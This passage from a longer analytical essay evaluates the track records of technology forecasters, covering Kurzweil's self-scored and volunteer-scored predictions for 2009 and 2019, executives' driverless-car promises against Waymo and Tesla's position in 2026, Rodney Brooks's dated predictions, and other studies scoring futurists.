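Kurzweil's chapters assume even faster progress, because he believed the doubling time was getting shorter. He predicted that in 2009 a $1,000 personal computer would perform a trillion calculations a second. In 2019, a $4,000 machine would perform 20 million billion, his estimate for the brain. Per dollar, that is a 5,000-fold improvement in ten years, or a doubling about every ten months.

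Kurzweil's forecast of computing speed for 2009 was right if the computer's graphics chip counts. His 2019 forecast was far too high. By then, $4,000 in 1999 dollars was equivalent to about $6,100, enough to buy five of the best graphics cards that most gamers would consider. Together, they performed nearly 70 trillion calculations a second, about 1/300 of what he had forecast.

Kurzweil could at best use a curve to predict how much computing a dollar would buy, and he had to judge for himself what people would do with it. He wrote that writers in 2009 would use "voice-activated word processing" and that keyboards would be rare by 2019. By 2019 phones did take dictation well, but most people still type, even to chatbots, perhaps because typing is private and easy to correct. Kurzweil's work in speech recognition helped him foresee that the software would work, but it may also have led him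 to overestimate how much people wanted to talk to it.

### How Kurzweil marked his own work

In January 2010 Kurzweil said that 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 were correct or nearly so. In October he put the count at 127 out of 147, or 86%, rating 115 "entirely correct", 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and three wrong.

Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two. He argued that he had made predictions for decades, not single years, and that his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. He illustrated this with a $20,000 bet against the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who converse with it can't tell it from a person. If a computer passed in 2033 instead, Kapor would win, but Kurzweil says his own picture of the future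 would still have been the right one.

That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the predicted technology will never arrive, but a weak one from Kurzweil, who took up forecasting to get the timing of products right. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, pointed out in IEEE Spectrum that a business launched in the 2000s to sell "cybernetic chauffeurs" or speech translation could have been in trouble if it had believed Kurzweil's book.

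Lateness explains little of Kurzweil's high score. Without the 12 late predictions he would still have 78%. Most of the score depends on how he interprets his own wording. He predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and marked this correct because people carry phones in their shirt pockets and clip music players to their sleeves. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He got close to a dozen by adding up a phone, camera, music player, headset, laptop and printer, and expected to pass it soon by counting each processor core as a computer.

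Kurzweil also marked as correct his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use. According to a 2008 market survey that Rennie cited, such chips would have about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015, six years after the target date. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that Kurzweil calls a thing "common" if it is on sale, whatever its price or popularity. If so, he was judging whether the chips were available, though most people would have taken the prediction to be about how widely they were used.

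Rennie also questioned how hard some of the correct predictions were to make. Kurzweil's admirers like to cite his 1990 forecast of portable computers linked to international networks of libraries and databases. But the French government began giving telephone subscribers free terminals for an online service, Minitel, in 1981, and by 1987 the French were using almost three million of them. Rennie argued that in 1990 the French already lived in the kind of society Kurzweil described.

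### What outside judges found

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, organised the independent assessment of the 172 statements about 2009. Eighteen people answered his online call for volunteers, and nine of them submitted a total of 531 judgements. Each worked through the statements in a different random order and rated them as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false.

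*Assessing Kurzweil* allowed volunteers to count any prediction for 2009 that had come true by 2011. It told them not to give vague statements the benefit of the doubt, and to ask whether a reader in 1999 could have used the prediction to make a profit. It also told them not to mark a statement down for being obvious.

The second group used Youtopia, a website where volunteers earn points. They chose which statements to judge, so their results are less reliable than those of the nine, who judged statements in a random order.

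The follow-up, *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), was much larger. Armstrong divided the chapter on 2019 into 105 statements, and 34 of the 46 volunteers returned ratings. Twenty-four of them rated every statement, and there were 3,078 ratings in total. He asked them to judge the world of 2019 and ignore the pandemic, which had since begun. About 12% of the ratings were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and just over half "false".

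| Scorer | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 about 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 about 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 about 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 about 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 about 2019 | 24% | About two-thirds |

The drop from 42% to 24% surprised even people who expected a drop. Before looking at the 2019 results, one reader who had seen the 2009 results guessed that 35 to 45% of the judgements would be "false".

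The volunteers were most positive about two statements that a problem would persist. The highest-rated was that "the human underclass continues as an issue". Armstrong defends this by arguing that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. But poverty has persisted through every earlier wave of technology, so such a prediction was very likely to come true. The second is more impressive. Kurzweil wrote that people would protect themselves with nearly unbreakable encryption while some database stored practically every move they made. Four years earlier, Gates had expected advertisers to respect everyone's privacy.

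The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all about virtual reality, and rated all five false. Kurzweil predicted that phone calls would include sharp three-dimensional images, seen through displays in glasses or contact lenses. A person could be fooled about whether somebody else was really in the room. A "tactile environment" entered through a booth would simulate touch convincingly. People would use it for medical examinations and for sex, and would often prefer it even with a human partner nearby. Armstrong remarks that technologists are always convinced that virtual reality is imminent.

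### Why the scores are so far apart

Kurzweil's score for 2009 depended heavily on whether partly correct predictions counted. Armstrong first checked ten randomly chosen predictions himself and found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one he couldn't classify. Another reader assessed the same sample and put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10 to 20%. Armstrong had accepted a prediction as "weakly true" if most of it held up, whereas the other reader required every part to be right.

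Dividing the text into separate statements counts some mistakes more than once, but this affects the score less than it might seem. Three of the five unanimous misses concern the touch booth, which can't be popular with doctors or lovers if nobody has built a convincing one. At least ten sentences in the 2019 chapter depend on displays in glasses or lenses, so one bad bet produced many misses. If 12 of the 105 statements were the same mistake and counted once, the total would fall to 94 and Kurzweil's score would rise from 24% to about 27%.

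Vague wording probably caused more of the disagreement. The volunteers disagreed most about the statement that computing is everywhere, "so a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue". The standard deviation of their ratings was 1.7, and it would have been 2 if half the judges had chosen "true" and half "false". One judge may have thought of American university students and another of schoolchildren in poor countries. For the statement that everyone now recognises the brain as a collection of specialised regions, 46% of the ratings were "cannot decide". Some readers thought this had been obvious for a century or more and wasn't a prediction.

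Kurzweil could also object that the judges didn't know the facts. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* noted that volunteers may underestimate how far a new technology has spread, and proposed showing them Kurzweil's evidence to see how many changed their minds.

Nobody knows what score a poor forecaster would have got. Armstrong says that even 30% is well above chance, but he has no figure for chance. One reader suggested comparing Kurzweil's predictions with those in a 1998 book by Joseph McMoneagle, who claims to see the future psychically. McMoneagle said that an average computer in 2008 would have 128 megabytes of memory. The real figure was around 2,000 megabytes, and anyone who extended the 1990s trend would have come close to it. Kurzweil's method does have an advantage on questions like this, but few of his claims about daily life are so simple.

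### Which misses have come true since

The table lists 15 of Kurzweil's claims that were false or doubtful in the year he set for them, with their status in late 2026. They are a selection of his misses, so the totals can't be used as a new score for the book. The dates are approximate.

| Claim | For | When it came true | What made it true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating telephones are in common use | 2009 | 2024 | Better software |
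| High-quality speech translation for most common pairs of languages | 2019 | 2024 | Better software |
| People communicate with computers as they would with a human assistant | 2019 | 2023, mostly in writing | Better software |
| People begin to have relationships with artificial companions | 2019 | 2023 | Better software |
| Telemedicine is widely used | 2009 | 2020 | Pandemic |
| Most meetings don't require people to be in the same place | 2019 | 2020 | Pandemic |
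| A student's lack of a computer is rarely an issue | 2019 | 2021, in the United States | Pandemic |
| Human teachers are often not near their students | 2019 | 2020, but no longer true | Pandemic |
| Most learning uses simulated teachers | 2019 | Not yet | |
| Intelligent roads are in use for long-distance travel | 2009 | Not yet | |
| Keyboards are rare | 2019 | Not yet | |
| People rarely use paper books | 2019 | Not yet | |
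| Phone calls routinely show three-dimensional images through glasses or lenses | 2019 | Not yet | |
| Household robots are ubiquitous and reliable | 2019 | Not yet | |
| Life expectancy is over 100 | 2019 | Not yet | |

Better software made four of the claims true. In the book, a fictional woman from 2009 says that translating telephones like hers are "constantly screwing up". In 2010 Kurzweil marked his prediction of translating telephones as correct because translation apps had gone on sale a few months earlier. But phones did not translate ordinary calls as people spoke until 2024, when Samsung added the feature for some languages.

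Kurzweil deserves considerable credit for his predictions about conversation. He wrote in 1999 that massively parallel neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples, would do most of the world's computing by 2019. Few people in the industry would have agreed, and today's conversational software is built on them. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* wrote in 2020 that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology but was much better on software. This is surprising, since he had derived the software claims from a hardware forecast that was 300 times too high. One explanation is that nobody needs to own a machine as powerful as a brain to talk to one, because many people now share computers in distant data centres and each pays a small part of the cost.

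The pandemic made another four claims true, although one of them is no longer true. The tools for remote meetings had existed for at least ten years, so if Kurzweil meant only that people *could* meet without travelling, he was right well before 2019. He probably meant that people would meet that way, since the chapter describes ordinary life. He expected this to happen because technology would become good enough to replace being there, but people did it in 2020 because they had to.

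After the emergency, many meetings stayed online because colleagues and clients had all learned the same tools at once. Schools kept the laptops they had bought for pupils, and patients still see doctors by video, though less than in 2020. But pupils went back to their classrooms, because most had learned less at home. Remote meetings therefore count as a late success for Kurzweil, helped by the emergency, while remote teaching matched his prediction only temporarily.

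Software can now explain fractions and answer a child's questions, and many students use it for homework, but human teachers still give most school lessons. Like Edison with film, Kurzweil predicted that a new medium would become the main way of teaching when it was only good enough to supplement other teaching. His prediction that roads would control cars also had a precedent, since GM had promised such roads for 1960, almost 50 years before Kurzweil's date.

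### Was he right, but ten years early?

Some readers have said that the world Kurzweil predicted for 2009 arrived in 2019. He may be ten years early about everything, in which case his 2019 predictions will come true in 2029. Or he may expect change to happen twice as fast as it does, in which case those predictions, made 20 years ahead, will come true in 2039. Both explanations imply a ten-year delay for 2009, so only the 2019 predictions can show which is right. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* gave the first a 15% chance and the second 25%. Armstrong expected neither, and thought some predictions would prove right, some premature and some wrong.

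The evidence since then supports Armstrong. The delays in the table range from one year to 15 and aren't longer for predictions made further ahead. Kurzweil expected translating telephones in 2009 and high-quality translation in 2019, but they arrived at about the same time because the same advance in software produced both. His claims have tended to come true in batches, one in 2020 and 2021 and another from 2023 to 2024, which neither a constant delay nor a constant ratio would produce.

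The claims that are still false don't look likely to come true within three years either. American life expectancy has risen by about two years since 1999, to 79, and at that rate it would take more than two centuries to reach 100. Publishers still sell far more printed books than electronic ones, and most homes with robots have only robot vacuum cleaners. According to IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil also expected the American economy and stock market to grow continuously through 2019, a prediction that the 2008 financial crisis made permanently false.

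A lenient rule on dates helps Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 more than those for 2009. Under Mullins's 30% margin, a claim about 2019 would count as correct if it came true between 2013 and 2025. Five of the 12 in the table came true in that period and have stayed true. The margin for the 2009 claims ends in 2012, and none of the three had come true by then.

A commenter on Slashdot (2020) proposed judging such predictions 20 years after their target date, since nobody can foresee when an invention will find investors. But Armstrong points out that many of Kurzweil's statements are "once true, always true", so his score will rise with time even if his sense of timing is poor. For the 2019 claims, a 20-year delay is as long as the forecast horizon, and with a margin that long even Mullins's blind guesser is right 60% of the time.

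Kurzweil's remarks about the Turing test are the best evidence that he was early rather than wrong. He wrote that in 2019 there would be "prevalent reports" of computers passing it, that experts would reject those reports because the interviews were too short or the judges too unsophisticated, and that the controversy would be growing. This describes 2025 well. In an experiment at the University of California, San Diego, people chatted by text for five minutes with a human and with GPT-4.5, a model from OpenAI, and took the model for the human 73% of the time. Critics replied that five minutes was too short. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor requires two-hour interviews, and he has three years left to win it.

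## Promises of driverless cars for everyone, 2012 to 2026

General Motors showed visitors automatically controlled cars in its 1939 exhibit, but the modern promises date from about 2012, when Google's cars were already driving themselves on public roads with a person ready to take over. Executives soon began predicting when driverless cars would arrive. The best-known forecasts came from Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google; Elon Musk, the chief executive of the electric-car maker Tesla; and John Zimmer, the co-founder and president of the ride-hailing company Lyft.

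Technologists' forecasts about driverless cars combined three kinds of claim, and some have proved much more accurate than others. The capability claim is that a car can drive itself, at least in some places. The adoption claim is about how many such cars there will be, where and by when. The effect claim is that roads will be safer and less congested and that people will stop owning cars.

### What Brin, Zimmer and Musk promised

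On 25 September 2012, the governor of California signed a law on self-driving cars at Google's headquarters. Google had lobbied for the law. Reports of the event differ on when Google co-founder Sergey Brin expected the cars to reach the public. Chea (2012), in *California governor signs driverless cars bill*, wrote for the Associated Press that Brin expected them to be commercially available within a decade. eTeknix's *Robot Cars Will Fill the Roads Within 5 Years Says Google Co-Founder* quotes him as saying "You can count on one hand the number of years" before ordinary people could experience them, and TechSpot also reported five years. Brin may have meant that people would ride in the cars by 2017 and buy them by 2022.

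Waymo, which Google's project became in 2016, opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. That was three years after the first deadline, twice the delay that Mullins's 30% margin allows, but two years before the second if a taxi ride counts. If Brin meant a car that people could buy, he was wrong, because carmakers still don't sell one that can take its owner across town unsupervised.

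The project's own target date was more accurate. Fortune (2016) reported that Google hoped to commercialise the technology by 2020, and it did, though only in one metropolitan area.

In September 2016, Zimmer predicted that most Lyft rides would be in driverless cars by 2021, according to IBTimes UK's *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars*. He also wrote that private car ownership would "all but end" in major American cities by 2025. Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Lyft’s President Says Car Ownership Will ‘All But End’ in U.S. Cities*, noted that this depended on both technology and regulation moving very fast. GM had invested $500 million in Lyft that January, and the two companies were planning driverless cars together.

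Musk has made so many forecasts that they matter more as a series than individually. In October 2014 he said that by 2023 people would be able to get into a car, go to sleep and wake up at their destination. A year later he expected full autonomy in about three years, and two months after that he expected it in about two years. In October 2016 he said that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to Times Square "without the need for a single touch". In February 2018 he said this could probably happen within three months, or six at most, but Tesla never gave the demonstration.

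Elon Musk made his boldest claim about adoption at an investor event in April 2019. According to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*, he said that "next year for sure" there would be "over a million robo taxis on the road". Tesla would update the software in cars that customers already owned, and the owners would hire them out, so the fleet would appear almost immediately if the software worked.

| Claim | Kind | Due | Outcome |
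|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people can experience a self-driving car (Brin, 2012) | Capability | 2017 | True in 2020, near Phoenix |
| Parking lots become parks (Brin, 2013) | Effect | No date | Not so far, on any noticeable scale |
| Most Lyft rides are driverless (Zimmer, 2016) | Adoption | 2021 | False. Nearly all still have a human driver. |
| Private car ownership all but ends in major US cities (Zimmer, 2016) | Effect | 2025 | False |
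| A Tesla crosses the country without a touch (Musk, 2016) | Capability | 2017 | Tesla never showed it. One owner reported doing it at the end of 2025, while watching the road. |
| Over a million Tesla robotaxis (Musk, 2019) | Adoption | 2020 | False. Tesla had none in 2020. |
| Tesla's driverless taxis reach half the US population (Musk, 2025) | Adoption | 2025 | False |

### Driverless taxis in late 2026

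The capability claim is now true in parts of many American cities. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 cities with a Waymo service at the end of October, and Waymo listed 15 more as next. Waymo began to let people in Denver, San Diego and Tampa ride in September, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, and San Diego and Tampa opened to everyone only in mid-October. Fraga (2026) reports in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* that the company's cars have driven more than 300 million miles without a driver.

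Waymo said in February that it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week. By September it was giving about 357,000 a week in California alone, according to state data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). If its cars in other states are about as busy, the national total would be around 600,000 a week.

Waymo's fleet is far smaller than the million cars Musk forecast. Waymo doesn't publish fleet sizes by city, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. The estimates for the ten largest city fleets add up to at least 3,600 cars, less than half of one percent of a million. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California, where people drive roughly 80 billion miles a quarter,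 or about 2,400 times as many.

Two other American companies carry passengers without a driver. Tesla runs taxis in eight cities in Texas and Florida and had driven 3.3 million unsupervised miles by October, about 1% of Waymo's total. It also offers rides around San Francisco, but with a supervisor in the car. Zoox, which Amazon owns, operates in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. In mid-2026 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that its San Francisco service was still not really available to the public. In China, Baidu and others run driverless taxis in several cities.

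### Crashes, traffic and car ownership

Brin said in 2012 that self-driving cars would be "far safer than human-driven cars", and of the claims about the cars' effects, this one has the best support. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The researchers work for the company, but they used crash reports that it must file with the federal government, so outsiders can check much of the work.

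Evidence about deaths alone is weaker. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have been involved in about four deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, too few for a reliable comparison. Hubbard reports 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters on record. That rate can't be compared with police statistics for human drivers, because it includes any contact, however minor, and people seldom report a scraped bumper.

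Brin also expected less congestion, but driverless taxis probably add to it now. In the third quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard. The average ride was 4.25 miles, and the car drove about 8.2 miles including the empty stretches before and after. Someone driving their own car would cover 4.25 miles, plus any distance needed to park. Hubbard suggests that Waymo added cars faster than riders over the summer and may also have been moving them into new areas. The empty share may therefore fall, and it has been as low as about 42%.

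Ride-hailing with human drivers had already disappointed people who hoped it would reduce traffic. The transport consultant Bruce Schaller (2019) summarised research showing that Uber and Lyft had increased traffic and reduced public transport use in big American cities. The companies replied that the shift was just beginning, and that people would later give up their cars and drive less.

People have not given up their cars. About seven in ten San Francisco households still have one, although the city has Waymo's largest fleet and good public transport by American standards. About nine in ten households have a car in Phoenix, where people have been able to hail a driverless car since 2020. New York is the one very large American city where most households have no car, and that was already true when Zimmer wrote.

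Zimmer put the cost of owning a car at about $9,000 a year. A 2025 price comparison in San Francisco found that an average Waymo ride cost about $20, more than an Uber or a Lyft. At that price, $9,000 buys 450 rides a year, or about 1.2 a day, and commuting to work and back already takes two. Driverless rides would have to become much cheaper before most car owners saved money by switching.

Brin's promise of transport for people who can't drive has come true where driverless taxis operate. A blind or drunk person in San Francisco can order one and travel alone. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) quotes the head of a San Diego foundation for older people, who says the service helps older people do more. Waymo had reason to choose a favourable quotation, but the benefit is easy to believe.

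### Why it took so long

Dmitri Dolgov, who worked on Google's project from its early days and now jointly runs Waymo, told Fortune in 2016 that the team had solved the first 90% of the problem within two years and had since spent most of its time on the last 10%, such as construction zones, cyclists' hand signals and emergency vehicles. The Day's *Google’s Brin joins California Gov. Jerry Brown at driverless car law signing* (2012) had already reported that the cars stopped at construction zones and made a person take over, and that Brin was sick of it.

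Rare situations are hard for driverless cars partly because a test fleet seldom encounters them. By September 2012 Google's cars had driven 300,000 miles. Over that distance, they had a 74% chance of never encountering a situation that comes up once in a million miles on average. Waymo has since driven far enough to encounter such a situation about 300 times.

In 2017 Elon Musk pointed out that a self-driving system that works 99.9% of the time isn't good enough, because nobody would fall asleep in a car that crashes once in a thousand trips. He predicted a solution in about two years.

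Waymo's cars still can't handle some situations alone. A car that is unsure can ask a person in a control centre, who looks at its camera images and tells it, for example, to turn left instead of right. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, says the companies don't publish how often this happens but that people believe it is every few miles. The California data show a much lower rate of about one stop for remote help every 200 miles, or 161,824 stops in three months. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since a car can also ask for advice without stopping.

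Remote help works badly when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark light as a stop sign, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. They encountered more than 7,000 dark lights that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 a time for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open, which a taxi driver would do at no extra charge.

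Mapping slows expansion too. Waymo makes a detailed map of each new area and sends cars through it with human drivers before it carries passengers there. Brooks saw these cars all along the peninsula south of San Francisco for much of 2025 before the company announced driverless service there. Musk forecast a million cars on the assumption that Tesla's cameras and software would work on any road without this preparation, but Tesla has also opened one city at a time.

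The cars are expensive. In 2021 Waymo's chief executive said that one of its vehicles, including its sensors and computers, cost no more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, a luxury saloon that sold for over $100,000. A million cars at $100,000 each would cost $100 billion, about six times what Waymo raised from investors in February 2026. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter.

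Regulation explains less of the delay than Musk and Zimmer implied when they made their forecasts conditional on it. California's 2012 law still required a licensed driver behind the wheel, and Waymo could not charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023. But Arizona placed few restrictions on the cars, and Waymo did not open to the public there until 2020.

Two accidents changed which companies were left. In the first, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her almost six seconds earlier but kept changing how it classified her, and the safety driver was looking at a phone instead of the road. Uber stopped testing for nine months and sold its self-driving business in 2020.

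The other accident happened in San Francisco in October 2023, when a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, GM's subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. GM closed the taxi service in December 2024, after spending around $10 billion on it. Public alarm about Cruise removed Waymo's closest rival without stopping the technology, and Waymo kept expanding throughout.

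### Counting Musk's forecasts

In *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, Spencer Greenberg, founder of the website Clearer Thinking, and his co-author M. tried to find every forecast Musk had made that had a deadline, since a forecast without one can never be proved false. They searched Musk's posts for words such as "predict" and "will", looked through news stories and interviews, asked an AI research tool for more, and checked each result by hand. They left out trivial forecasts and ones Musk could easily make true himself. They also published a first version, which thousands of people saw, so that readers could send in missing forecasts.

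Of the remaining 43 forecasts, seven (16%) came true on time. Two of the 17 about Tesla and cars did, as did two of the ten about SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. He did better on society in general, with two of six, but the numbers are too small to mean much.

Musk said in 2024 that he aims for the 50% point when choosing dates, so that half of his forecasts come true early and half late. Greenberg and M. cite this in reply to people who say his forecasts are only marketing, or deadlines meant to push his staff. If he did choose dates this way, and the forecasts were independent, the chance of seven or fewer out of 43 coming true on time would be about one in 220,000. They aren't independent, since several are about the same self-driving software, but bad luck is still a very poor explanation.

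Greenberg and M. admit that they may have missed some of Musk's successes, because journalists may report his failures more eagerly. Their rule is also strict, since a forecast that comes true a month late counts the same as one that never does. But a more lenient rule would still count his forecasts about full autonomy as wrong. In October 2015 he expected it in about three years, and Tesla first carried passengers with no supervisor in the car more than ten years later, in a few cities.

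Missing deadlines also didn't make Musk more cautious. In 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023 he said that Teslas would drive themselves by the end of the year. Edison renewed his missed deadline for film in schools once, but Musk has renewed his almost every year, and he now makes similar promises about household robots. In January 2026 he expected that by December Tesla's driverless cars would be available in 25% to 50% of the country, but with less than a month left, they cover far less.

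Musk's longest-range forecast was the least wrong. In 2014 he predicted that people would be able to sleep in a self-driving car in 2023. Waymo passengers near Phoenix could do so in 2020, and passengers in some Tesla taxis can now, but Tesla owners still can't in their own cars. He made that forecast before Tesla had any driver-assistance software to sell. Tesla later charged customers thousands of dollars for a package called Full Self-Driving, promising that it would one day drive the car by itself, which gave the company a financial reason to promise early dates. Investors sued over Musk's statements about self-driving, but in 2024 a federal judge dismissed the case, accepting that the statements were "corporate puffery".

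### Rodney Brooks's cautious dates

Brooks also builds and sells technology, but not driverless cars. He co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and now runs a company that sells warehouse robots. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. For some he also gives a latest year, and he labels a few "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

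| Prediction of January 2018 | Brooks's date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Almost certainly right. Waymo serves 15. |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within an area of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Too cautious. Waymo offered this in San Francisco by 2024. |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 to 2031 | Probably too optimistic. No city has plans for it. |
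| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | Not before 2027 | Right, but the share was under 8.5% in 2025. |
| A new "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Right about the date. He didn't foresee that it would be language models. |

In January 2026, Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up well and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall. In mid-2026 he marked seven more as settled before their dates arrived, which left 19 open. One of the seven was regular suborbital tourism, which he had expected by 2026. Of the two companies in the business, one had paused its flights to build new vehicles and the other to work on Moon landings.

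In his scorecard, he compares his record with the industry's using a chart of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true.

But Brooks's method makes it easier to score well. A prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2028 is right if it happens in 2028, in 2090 or never, so a sceptic who gives only earliest dates is wrong only when something happens sooner. His predictions still took some courage in 2018, because they ruled out what most of the industry was promising. They are more useful for judging what won't happen soon than for estimating when something will.

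Brooks also grades his own predictions, and his most important miss shows the problem with doing so. Waymo's service in San Francisco came eight years before the earliest date he had given for such a service. He accepts that it looks like what he described but hesitates to call it a miss, because people help the cars remotely and the cars stop in fewer places than a taxi driver would. His 2018 prediction didn't mention remote help. He has narrowed the word "driverless" so that fewer of his cautious predictions look wrong, much as Kurzweil stretched his wording so that more of his came true. Brooks did relax the definition for his 50-city prediction, but that prediction holds under either definition.

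Brooks and Waymo both forecast how many cities the company would serve in 2026. Waymo started the year in five cities, and Brooks expected it to reach ten. In February Waymo said that new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during the year, including London and Tokyo. By the end of October it had added ten, all in the United States.

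## What larger collections of scored forecasts show

A forecaster who makes 500 predictions and gets only 4% right can still advertise 20 successes. The programmer Dan Luu, who scored Kurzweil at 7%, uses this arithmetic to explain how people with poor records become famous for foresight.

Lists of famous forecasts are a poor basis for general lessons, since people also remember the comic misses. Quartz retells 25 forecasts from the mid-1990s, including Gates's wallet PC and a 1995 *Newsweek* article in which the astrophysicist Clifford Stoll ridiculed online shopping. It concludes that the successful forecasters reasoned from the underlying technology, while the worst ones assumed that things would stay as they were. But its list includes the paperless office, which forecasters had also predicted from what computers would make possible. Offices instead used more paper through much of the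 1990s, partly because printers got cheaper and faster.

Elon University and the Pew Internet & American Life Project collected predictions from the early 1990s. Their archive includes claims by people who never became famous for them, such as Mark Stahlman's accurate 1994 forecast about family videophones. But Caslon Analytics notes that it features "the usual suspects", among them Stoll and Nicholas Negroponte of the MIT Media Lab. The archive could give a fair success rate only if someone drew claims from it at random and graded all of them, including the dull ones.

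### Three science fiction writers

Arb Research scored predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein for Karnofsky. All three were writers, so they had no machines to sell and no inside knowledge of a company's plans. Arb searched 475 files of their non-fiction, about a third of what they had written, and found hundreds of predictions. Contractors helped to grade them, and Arb offered readers $5 for every entry their corrections changed.

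Karnofsky counted only predictions made at least 30 years ahead and left out ambiguous cases and near misses. He gives totals for all predictions and for those about what technology could do. Subtracting the second from the first gives the totals for predictions about the economy and culture.

| Writer | All predictions | What technology could do | Economy and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 right (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
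| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three writers predicted what technology could do more accurately than how it would affect the economy and culture. Together they got 51% of the technical predictions right and 35% of the others. This supports Muehlhauser's impression that futurists judge feasibility better than social consequences.

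Asimov's predictions impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 people would use a telephone's screen to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Also in 1964, Clarke predicted that in perhaps 50 years people could do business from Bali as easily as from London. But in 1960 he had imagined factories using fusion power to extract copper from the sea.

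Karnofsky concluded that the record "seems fine", meaning that the writers were mediocre but far from hopeless. Leech (2022) wrote in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that Arb thought they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky admits that he has no benchmark for "fine" and had to judge by how hard the predictions looked. Those judgements can change. Arb later lowered the difficulty of Clarke's prediction about Bali, and Karnofsky disagreed. A bigger weakness is that most of the predictions had no dates, so a claim from 1950 could have had about 70 years to come true before Arb graded it.

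Language models may reduce the work of this kind of scoring. Spicer had OpenAI's models score the Asimov article that Arb had scored, then compared the results. Arb had found 14 predictions and the models found 15. Ten matched, and seven of those got the same score. Where the scores differed, the models were usually harsher. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Spicer had adjusted the instructions several times to bring the scores closer to Arb's, and the comparison covered only one article. The time saved would also be limited, because collecting the texts took five of the project's eight weeks.

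### Futurists with much lower scores

Luu published his own assessment in 2022. To avoid picking forecasters whose records he already knew, he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and kept those whose predictions were old enough to check. He graded each prediction as written, so a near miss counted as a miss, and he dropped statements that something "may" happen.

Only three of the futurists made enough clear predictions for a percentage to be meaningful. Kurzweil got four of 59 right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right in the first part of his 1997 book *Visions*. Patrick Dixon, a British business speaker, got eight of 79 right, or 10%, in the opening chapters of *Futurewise* (1998).

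Dixon wrote a lot about daily life. He was right that mobile phones would replace landlines in most places, and that digital cameras would replace film for ordinary users by 2010. But he also predicted that a scanner in the rubbish bin would reorder food by 2000, and that typing would be obsolete by 2008. He saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper, and concluded that by 2005 most executives would have more lines at home than they had at work when he was writing. He was wrong because a family with mobile phones has no use for extra lines, however cheap they are.

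The main weakness of Luu's evaluation is that he graded the predictions by himself. He also read only part of the books by Kaku and Dixon, though he started at the beginning to avoid choosing the worst passages. A list of famous futurists probably favours people who made bold claims, since cautious ones seldom become famous for their predictions.

### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

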